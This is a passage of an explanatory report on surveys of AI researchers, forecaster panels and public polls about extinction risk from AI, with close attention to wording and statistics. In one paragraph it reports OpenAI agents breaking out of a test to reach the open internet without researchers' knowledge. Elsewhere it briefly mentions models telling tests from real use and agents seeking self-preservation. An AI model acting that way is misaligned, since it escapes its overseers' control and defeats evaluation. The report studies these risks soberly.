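Signatories of open letters and co-authors of joint papers choose themselves or one another. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published a paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. The paper shows that prominent critics and senior people inside the companies could agree on a text, but like the 2023 extinction statement, it doesn't measure what their colleagues think.

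### What AI researchers answered in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Forum users usually quote the 2023 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that round's answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues.

All respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide a probability of 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The basic question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second was how likely people's inability to control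 AI was to cause the same outcome, and a third added a limit of 100 years.

| Question | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, as one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

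(In one place the paper describes the last column as people who gave more than 10 per cent. That can't be right for the second question, because if 51 per cent had given more than 10, the median would have been above 10 too.)

"Experts see a 5 per cent chance of extinction" is a loose summary, because the figure also covers disempowerment, which includes futures in which people are alive but have permanently lost any say over what happens. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that extinction was a small part of it, since several people wrote in other disasters and AI researchers she talks to often worry more about something else.

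In the second row of the table, people asked about AI ruining humanity through loss of control gave slightly higher probabilities than people asked about AI ruining humanity in any way. This is odd, because one way can't be more probable than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, and chance could explain a gap of four points. But other changes of wording had effects far too large for chance to explain. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked when machines could do every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, they gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

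The most extreme example comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who got the usual question. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means one in a million would naturally type 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good answer to the suggestion that respondents entered 5 per cent by mistake when they meant zero, but it does less to show that they had a settled number in mind before anyone asked.

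In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Seventy per cent of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, though 55 per cent thought people's concerns about AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research. A typical respondent could agree with sceptics that the public discussion was ill-informed and with safety researchers that the danger deserved more work.

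Researchers held these views before ChatGPT. In 2016, the median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was already 5 per cent. Not long before that, by David Krueger's account, nearly every colleague he spoke to mocked the idea. Researchers can mock an idea in conversation and still give it a 5 per cent chance in an anonymous survey. Concern did not rise steadily after 2016, as the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023, the year of ChatGPT's first success and the extinction statement.

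### How one set of answers supports two headlines

Someone who reads that the median is 5 per cent may conclude that experts aren't worried. Someone who reads that nearly half gave at least 10 per cent may conclude that they are terrified. To see how both come out of the same data, suppose that 100 researchers answer the basic question as follows:

- 30 say 1 per cent.
- 23 say 5 per cent.
- 20 say 10 per cent.
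- 15 say 25 per cent.
- 12 say 75 per cent.

The individual answers are invented, but they reproduce the real survey's summary figures. When the 100 answers are sorted from lowest to highest, the 50th and 51st are both 5 per cent, so the median is 5 per cent. The answers add up to 1,620, so the mean is 16.2 per cent, the same mean that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes for the 2023 survey. Of the 100 people, 47 gave an answer of 10 per cent or more.

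The mean is over three times the median because the twelve pessimists gave very high answers, which account for 900 of the 1,620 points. Without them the mean would fall to 8.2 per cent, while the median would still be 5. Neither figure is the "true" expert estimate. The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are. The mean weights every answer equally, which makes sense if any of them might be right, but it also allows a dozen people to nearly double the result.

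Most experts in this group think extinction unlikely, since 88 of the 100 put its probability below 50 per cent, but a large share gave estimates well above Britain's limit for industrial hazards. The Health and Safety Executive has long treated 1 in 10,000 a year as the most that such a hazard may add to a member of the public's risk of death. If the danger of extinction is spread evenly over a century, a total of 10 per cent is roughly 1 in 950 each year. The estimates of the 47 people who said 10 per cent or more are therefore at least ten times the limit, and those of the 23 who said 5 per cent are about five times the limit. An estimate of 1 per cent is almost exactly at the limit, and regulators are usually stricter about accidents that could kill many people at once.

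One weakness of the comparison is that engineers estimate the chance of a dam or valve failing from records of past failures, whereas the researchers were guessing. A guess of 10 per cent from someone who knows the technology is a good reason to investigate, but it would be a mistake to use it in a safety calculation as if it were a measurement.

### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts' fourth survey appeared in September 2026, during the uproar over Jacob Coxon's resignation, but respondents answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023 and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. AI Impacts kept 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by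 mistake.

The median answer to the basic question rose from 5 to 10 per cent in a year, but the other figures moved much less. The mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. With all three versions of the question combined, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, compared with about 47 per cent in 2023. The median jumped because people like round numbers. Few answers fall between 5 and 10, so the median moves from one to the other as soon as slightly more than half of the group reaches 10. Concern probably did rise, but only a tenth of the people invited responded, and a shift of four or five points among them is well short of a doubling.

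In the combined answers, 26 per cent put the chance at 25 per cent or more. People who share these fears may still disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked respondents which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the same. Support for "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 per cent.

Most of them also had other worries ahead of extinction. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and around 70 per cent thought the same of dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses. For two scenarios about powerful AI with badly set goals, the figures were 46 and 43 per cent. In a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main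 concern in an open question. As Portfolio points out, this doesn't contradict AI Impacts. O'Donovan's survey measured how researchers ranked the risk and AI Impacts measured how probable they thought it was, but people on forums regularly quote one as a refutation of the other.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

A survey suffers from selection bias when the people who answer differ from those who don't in a way that affects the result. The audience at a public discussion of AI existential risk at Harvard is an extreme case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts' basic one, asked before the event, was in the range of 40 to 60 per cent. They had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, which probably explains much of the gap between their answer and that of AI Impacts' respondents, although the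 question had changed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime.

AI Impacts took several steps to avoid this. It wrote to every author whose address it could find, described its topic in 2023 only as the future of AI progress, paid respondents about $50 each and sent reminders. Fifteen per cent of those invited took part that year. AI Impacts also reports that about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so sceptics can't have quit in large numbers over the extinction questions.

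Grace's best evidence that worried people didn't push up the result is a comparison within the survey. Respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This makes it hard to believe that AI safety enthusiasts produced the result, but it doesn't rule out a milder bias at the other end. Researchers who regard any forecast about superhuman machines as a waste of time may have deleted the invitation, and so would be missing even from the group that had "thought little" about it. In 2024 Grace asked non-respondents for their reasons. Only twelve replied, too few to draw conclusions about the many thousands who hadn't responded. Two of the twelve said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have, for instance that long-term risks would draw attention away from present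 ones.

In the newest survey, about half (51 per cent) of those who answered put the probability at 10 per cent or more. If researchers who ignored the invitation were only half as likely to think so, the share among everyone invited would be about 28 per cent, which is still more than one in four. This kind of bias could bring the share down to a level most people would call fringe, say 5 per cent, only if practically none of the non-respondents held the view.

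Staff at leading AI companies, who see new systems first, are probably also under-represented, because these companies publish less at academic venues than they used to. Other experts won't give a number at all. *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, on the Swedish news site Omni, reports on a questionnaire that the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* sent to Nordic researchers and other experts, 50 of whom took part. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little is known to make an estimate. This last view is common and respectable, but it can't affect a median, because people who decline to give a number aren't counted.

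Forum users sometimes cite a chatbot's estimate alongside those of experts. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. Kauk warns that the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which include the published surveys, and developers' choices in shaping the models' answers, so the 10 per cent in the title is probably not independent support for the researchers' estimates.

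### Does knowing the arguments make people more worried?

Safety researchers often suspect that their critics haven't read the literature. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with 111 people who had published in AI, worked in it or studied it at graduate level. He emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most respondents were academics.

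The most quoted result is that 78 per cent (77 in Field's table) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the same survey, 43 per cent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both. Holding both views is sensible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want the people who build the technology to take care. Agreement with the first statement is therefore weak evidence of how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is.

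Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would also seek things like self-preservation and resources because they would help it achieve that goal. In the detailed results, 21 per cent knew the idea well or fairly well, about 16 per cent knew a little, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The paper's summary mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all. Even with the correction, it is striking that so many people with training in AI didn't know one of the main arguments for expecting loss of control.

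People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no connection, so differences in familiarity would account for about 5 per cent of the differences in opinion. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15 per cent thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But under a quarter of the sample knew the subject, so the 15 per cent is about four people.

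Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the research. That may be so, but the same correlation would appear if worry led people to read about AI safety, or if sceptics read a little, found it silly and stopped. Working in safety could also explain the correlation, since safety researchers are paid to know these terms and are unlikely to have taken the job if they thought the risk imaginary. There were also very few safety researchers in the sample, as Field's percentages and averages only fit if seven or eight of them answered.

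One part of the survey tested whether reading arguments about AI safety changes people's opinions. Field randomly gave each person one of four short texts, so that any difference in opinion afterwards would be due to what they had read. The texts included a passage by Stuart Russell on why AI might not do what we want and a magazine article that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman AI. People became slightly more concerned, but by too little to distinguish from chance, and the serious arguments had no more effect than the magazine article. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Years of study might also change opinions more than five minutes of reading. Still, the only direct test so far doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they read the arguments.

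Field's respondents split more clearly by how they imagined future AI. Some pictured a tool without goals of its own that people could switch off, while others pictured an agent that would come to protect itself. Anthis and colleagues' interviewees disagreed in the same way, so reading more about agents with the wrong goals may do little to persuade someone who doesn't believe AI will be an agent.

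### Forecasters and panels

AI researchers know how AI works, but most have no particular training in prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, has therefore compared them with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues summarise, 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3 per cent for AI specialists. Sceptics cite the superforecasters' figure because of their strong record. That record comes from questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and nobody knows whether the skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

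The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts and forecasters and scores their predictions as they come due. According to Portfolio, the median expert expects far less near-term progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. In late spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. In a report on the panel, carried in Greek by Insider.gr, *Bloomberg* writes that the short answer to whether AI will kill us all is that nobody knows. Its second-best answer is that AI probably won't, but the odds are still worrying.

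Figures from this panel need careful reading. The institute at first presented one of them, 23 per cent for "rapid" AI progress by 2030, as the probability of that scenario. A forum user called titotal caught the error, which the experts had missed, and the institute corrected its report, according to readers' comments under *Introducing LEAP: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. If every expert were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and 77 per cent a slower one, the average answer would be 23 per cent, yet none of them would expect most of the panel to choose it.

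Another panel's estimates were far more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts rate a question anonymously, read one another's reasons and then rate it again. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks this way over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. Under many risk-management frameworks, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years is "intolerable" and must be reduced, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

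However, an outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, financial losses of over $100 billion (which a single bad hurricane can cause), or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A panellist who expected enormous financial losses from cyberattacks could therefore give a high estimate and still think extinction absurd. The experts' choices of their top three concerns were also scattered, and weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent. The study is evidence that many specialists expect serious trouble soon, but it is not a forecast of human extinction.

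Unlike these panels, the International AI Safety Report is meant to establish what the evidence shows. More than 100 experts write it under Bengio's leadership, with advisers nominated by some 30 governments and several international organisations. According to the 2026 edition, published in February, current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control but are improving at relevant ones, such as working for long periods without help. The report also says that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

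Both sides can quote this honestly, sceptics for the finding that today's systems can't do it and worried people for the finding that they're getting closer. The report also cautions that results from tests before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Governments therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may mean choosing measures that turn out to be useless, while waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

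The February text also predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Hundreds of the agents coordinated to reach the open internet. OpenAI was able to step in, so this was not loss of control in the full sense, and it doesn't show that the panel was wrong. But anyone who quotes the reassuring part of the report in the autumn of 2026 should mention that it predates the attack.

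### Is the extinction view "fringe" among experts?

In September 2026, days after Coxon's warning, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by the *Hindustan Times* said that only "a fringe" of the industry's experts believe that AI will wipe out humanity. The next sentence added that even some people who think AI could destroy humanity consider it improbable and preventable. "Fringe" here describes the experts who believe AI will wipe out humanity, not everyone who worries that it could, so the article doesn't show that the worry itself is fringe, although sceptics could quote it that way.

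If "will" means "more likely than not", the surveys broadly agree with the *Journal*. In AI Impacts' newest survey, 26 per cent of respondents gave extinction or similar disempowerment a chance of at least 25 per cent. The share who put it above 50 per cent must be lower, and the share who meant literal extinction is presumably lower still. Whether a minority of, say, one in ten is "fringe" is a matter of taste. The word also suggests that these people are cranks, which a count of opinions can't show.

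The view that AI *might* cause extinction or something comparable is not fringe among researchers. Half of the respondents gave it at least a 10 per cent chance, and the example of non-respondents shows that only a strong bias would make that view rare. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, signed by many prominent experts, also treats extinction as a possibility. It asks governments and others to make reducing the risk a priority, but does not predict that extinction will happen. Several researchers have since given personal estimates of between 10 and 70 per cent, though a note in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) shows that they attached different time limits and conditions.

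The claim about "industry experts" is harder to check. AI Impacts surveys people who have published academic papers. Field's industry group was slightly more inclined than the academics to call the risks overstated, but it seems to have had only fourteen members. The *Journal*'s evidence includes an executive coach who spoke to about a dozen chief executives of technology startups at one event and found that none took the threat seriously. Running a software company doesn't make someone an expert on whether people can control a superhuman machine, although the same objection applies to many of the academics.

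*Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports a small survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews from early October 2026. About 10 per cent expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative, while almost half expected it to be good. Asked whether an AI system able to improve itself could become a major risk to humanity within five years, 30 per cent found this very plausible, 33 per cent somewhat plausible, and only 8 per cent not plausible at all. So about as few respondents ruled out this risk as expected an extremely negative long-run effect. However, a "major risk" may be much less than extinction, and with so few respondents each of these figures could easily be off by several points.

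## What the public believes, and how the wording changes the answer

Depending on the 2026 poll, either a quarter or three-quarters of Americans fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Both figures accurately report what people answered, but the pollsters asked about different events, offered different answer choices, and combined different answers to get their headline figures.

### Five polls and their questions

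In a poll for Yahoo News in October 2025, YouGov asked Americans how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". Fifty-three per cent said it was very or somewhat likely that AI "will destroy humanity" (YouGov, 2025).

More polls followed in the autumn of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation message. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll Politico commissioned in mid-September, in which 63 per cent of 2,064 adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The article rounds this up to "about two-thirds". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival.

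ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos then surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73 per cent for hacking of secure computer systems and 65 per cent for loss of many jobs. The lowest figure of the year came from the magazine The Argument, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters around the start of June. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

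| Poll | What people judged | Answers counted | Total | Strongest answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | AI "will destroy humanity" at some point | Very or somewhat likely | 53% | 20% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% | – |
| Politico, September 2026 | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | Moderate risk, significant risk or almost certain | 63% | 17% |
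| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% | 38% |
| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos, October 2026 | The growth of AI leads to human extinction | High risk | 33% | – |

Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is far higher than the 33 per cent ABC found within the following fortnight, but it includes 35 per cent who were only somewhat concerned. Without them it falls to 38 per cent, and Politico's total falls to 37 without the 26 per cent who chose "moderate". All three autumn polls therefore put the share of Americans who take the danger very seriously at roughly a third or slightly more. The close match may be partly luck, because the answers don't mean quite the same thing. ABC's figure may also combine two answers, since iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the poll, refers to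 "high or very high" risks.

Headlines often exaggerate results like these. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) is based on the Politico poll, but the most common answer among that majority was "moderate". Another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none.

### How one opinion produces different answers

The same opinion can look like concern in one poll and doubt in another. A woman who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 per cent, as many AI researchers do, would probably answer "not very likely" to YouGov's question, which would place her among the 47 per cent who thought the destruction of humanity unlikely. She would probably answer "moderate" to Politico and "somewhat concerned" to Quinnipiac, which would put her in the worried majority both times. Her answer to ABC would depend on whether she considers 10 per cent a high risk, as she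 might well for a plane crash but not for rain.

Answers also depend on what event the question describes. Agreeing that AI "could potentially threaten" survival commits people to much less than agreeing that it "will destroy humanity". The question in Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for a campaign group, is even easier to agree with. It asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave biological and nuclear weapons and the blackmailing of users as examples. Sixty-three per cent said yes. That group could include people worried about nuclear war, people worried about blackmail, and people who think either is merely possible.

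Answers to a question about "concern" depend on both how likely people think an outcome is and how bad they think it would be. In April 2023, YouGov asked separately how likely various causes were to wipe out humanity and how concerned people were about them. Sixty-two per cent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to do so, but only 42 per cent were concerned about one. For AI, the figures were nearly equal, at 44 and 46 per cent. People can also be very concerned about an outcome they consider improbable.

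When a survey question sets no deadline, people may think a disaster likely only because there is so much time for it to happen. In the same 2023 poll, 18 per cent thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause, and 51 per cent thought so when the period was a thousand years. The survey for Yahoo News set no deadline, which may explain why 53 per cent expected AI to destroy humanity but only 32 per cent expected it to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives.

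Pollsters also have to decide what to do with people who have no opinion. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a September poll by Reuters and Ipsos in which 39 per cent said that AI was having a negative impact on society and 11 per cent a positive one. The other half were unsure or didn't answer. In the ABC poll three weeks later, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent good, leaving almost nobody undecided. The wording differed a little, but most of the change probably came from people who would have preferred not to choose. If so, they were more inclined to choose "good", since "good" gained 31 points and "bad" gained 18.

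### Did earlier questions put the idea into people's heads?

Sceptics often suspect that pollsters alarm people before asking how worried they are. The suspicion is reasonable, and Fox News warns readers of its polls that "question wording and order can influence results". YouGov's first survey on extinction from AI, in April 2023, was open to this objection. YouGov first asked people whether AI would overtake human intelligence, then mentioned an open letter about "profound risks to society and humanity", and then asked about the end of the human race. Forty-six per cent were very or somewhat concerned.

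After complaints, YouGov ran a second poll within days. The new poll left out the question about AI's intelligence and moved the one about the letter to after the extinction questions. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, then listed AI beside eight other threats, and it let people say that extinction from AI was impossible, which 10 per cent did. The share of people concerned was again 46 per cent, so the earlier questions in the first poll had made no visible difference.

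Naming a cause did seem to make people more concerned. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, 43 per cent were concerned. Later, 66 per cent were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried about extinction by nuclear war is worried about extinction. They suggest that people express more concern when a question gives them something definite to picture, as "AI will end the human race" does.

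YouGov also tried three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57 per cent when people heard no arguments, 61 per cent when they heard about the letter, and 60 per cent when they also heard from its critics. Only about 330 people answered each version, too few to detect differences this small. The first poll had used the second version word for word and found 69 per cent support, eight points higher. That gap is larger than any between the three versions. Question order or fading interest in the letter may have contributed to it.

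### How settled the opinions are

Some people answer a pollster's question without having thought about it. For all five predictions in the Yahoo News survey, "somewhat likely" was the most popular answer. Sixty-one per cent said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent said it was likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24 per cent said both. The question had no "not sure" option, so many people may have used "somewhat likely" to mean "I suppose it could happen".

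People can give answers that seem inconsistent without being confused. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 per cent of Americans said that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 per cent said it would have valuable ones. At least a fifth must have expected both, which is reasonable because most technologies have both.

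A better test is to ask the same people again. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,241 adults who answered in February or March and again in June or July. The overall results hardly changed, with 42 per cent expecting AI's impact on the country to be negative the first time and 39 per cent the second. But many individuals changed their answers. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. People's reports of how often they had used AI in the past month were about as stable, with a correlation of 0.66, though such habits do change. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, and opinions on a subject so remote from daily life may well be less stable.

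Pollsters can show whether concern is growing only by repeating a question word for word, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long series of comparable data are rare. YouGov's question about the end of the human race provides one of the few. Concern fell from 46 per cent in April 2023 to 36 per cent late in 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) then recorded 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in June, a rise barely larger than chance could produce in samples of that size.

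The autumn 2026 polls used different questions, so they can't show how much the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's message raised concern about extinction. Quinnipiac did repeat a question about whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life. Fifty-three per cent expected more harm, little changed since March.

### Believing in a risk and giving it priority

When pollsters ask about several dangers together, extinction tends to come well down the list. In the ABC poll it came behind hacking, job losses, people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62 per cent) and economic inequality (54 per cent). When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing so on their own. The AI researchers in AI Impacts' newest survey also tended to be more concerned about misuse than loss of control. In YouGov's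 2023 list of nine possible causes of extinction, AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that in Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears, AI's harm to politics ranked third in 2026 and its harm to the economy seventh, the first time such fears had reached the top ten. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek account of the survey, adds that 2026 was also the first year the survey asked specifically about worries over AI. The ranking therefore shows that many people have these fears but can't show that the fears are new, though the survey is sometimes cited as evidence that fear of AI has risen sharply. Both fears concern society's institutions rather than its survival, and corrupt government officials remained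 the greatest fear, at 61.1 per cent.

The widest gap is between believing in the danger and voting on it. Only 6 per cent of the voters in The Argument's poll listed AI among their two most important issues. Of the 27 per cent who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten left AI off their list (25 per cent of the whole sample). The phrase "don't care" in the title of Jain's piece goes too far, since these voters may have ranked AI third, after the cost of living and health care, or doubted that any candidate could do much about it. But people who firmly expected AI to kill them would presumably rank it higher, so many of the 27 per cent probably do not hold the belief firmly.

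Jain and a colleague argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Annenberg's figures on data centres fit this explanation. In about four months, the share of respondents who opposed building them in their own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, while expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed.

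### Slower, but not stopped

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most also wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop. Their reasons for not stopping included competition with China and hopes for medicine. Among Annenberg's respondents, medical research was the only one of thirteen areas in which more people expected AI to do good (57 per cent) than harm (16 per cent).

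Politico's poll seems to contradict this, since 48 per cent agreed that AI was "good enough" and that its development should pause. The only alternative reported was to continue development for its benefits, which 31 per cent chose, while Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 22 per cent were undecided. Someone who wanted slower development had no suitable answer. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 per cent chose to slow down while 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. A pause or a conditional stop is also easier to support than a permanent one. A campaigner who cites the 48 per cent as support for a ban therefore overstates the evidence, as does an accelerationist who cites the CBS result to show that people are content with the present pace.

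Few of these questions mention a downside that most people would feel. Quinnipiac found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but people who want a slowdown wouldn't see that as a drawback. In the Reuters poll, 73 per cent thought safe and responsible development more important than staying ahead of other countries, and 23 per cent thought the opposite. Pollsters might get a different answer if they asked people to accept, say, a five-year delay in new cancer drugs.

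### The public compared with the experts

In AI Impacts' newest survey, about half of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something comparable. Most of those researchers would not have called the outcome likely, whereas about half of the public told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. On this comparison, the public is considerably more pessimistic.

The Pew Research Center avoided the problem by asking both groups the same questions in 2024. In the results, published in April 2025, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Fifty-one per cent of the public but only 15 per cent of the experts felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. But these questions were about AI's effects in general, and an expert can expect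 AI to do a lot of good and still see a serious chance of disaster.

I have no later survey that asked both groups about extinction from AI, but YouGov came close by asking how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. Forty-one per cent of all respondents were concerned, as were 43 per cent of those who had ever worked in the technology industry. The second group includes salespeople and accountants as well as engineers, so its members are not necessarily experts. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people who have worked in the industry find the fear ridiculous.

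People who are more familiar with AI are not consistently more or less worried about it. In April 2023, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Late in 2024, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with an average of 36 per cent. In 2026, however, 46 per cent of weekly users in the Chapman survey feared AI's effect on politics, compared with 55 per cent of people who never used it. Users may be more worried than non-users about extinction but less worried about political harm. The kinds of people who use AI have also changed. Early users probably tended to be young, and in 2023 adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to worry about extinction from AI.

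All these polls covered Americans, who are unusually worried about AI. In a 25-country survey that Pew published in October 2025, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, among the highest shares of any country surveyed, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans.

### Two claims that the polls don't support

Many people worry about AI wiping out humanity, though forum users sometimes say that nobody outside a few websites does. The 17 per cent who told Politico that this was almost certain would alone amount to roughly 45 million American adults. Some of them surely answered without thinking, as people do in online polls. In 2023, 25 per cent told YouGov that they were concerned about extinction through alien invasion, which gives a rough idea of how many people will express concern about almost anything. Nearly twice as many in that poll were concerned about extinction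 through AI.

The worry is also bipartisan. In Politico's poll, 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70 per cent of Harris voters, although Trump has called the warnings a hoax. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe it, and 26 per cent thought they were marketing their products. A milder version of the forum claim holds up, since few people outside those websites have made AI one of their main political concerns. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, likewise describes Americans' knowledge of AI as broad but not deep.

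Widespread worry about AI doesn't show that the worry is justified, either. Blaze Media, reporting Politico's figures, points out that public belief in these things doesn't make them true. If YouGov's 53 per cent proved that AI will destroy humanity, the larger figure of 61 per cent would prove that it will never surpass human intelligence. Most respondents have no information about advanced AI beyond what they have heard from experts, companies and the news. If the public became more worried because researchers warned them, treating the two groups' concern as separate evidence would count the same warning twice.

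## Misuse: forum arguments about weapons and hacking against the tests

More Americans think AI poses a high risk of hacking than of extinction, and LessWrong users wrote more about misuse after ChatGPT came out. Misuse is much easier to study than extinction, because researchers can set a task and count how many people or models complete it. So far the results on biological weapons are inconclusive, while those on hacking have mostly contradicted the sceptics.

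### The usual exchange

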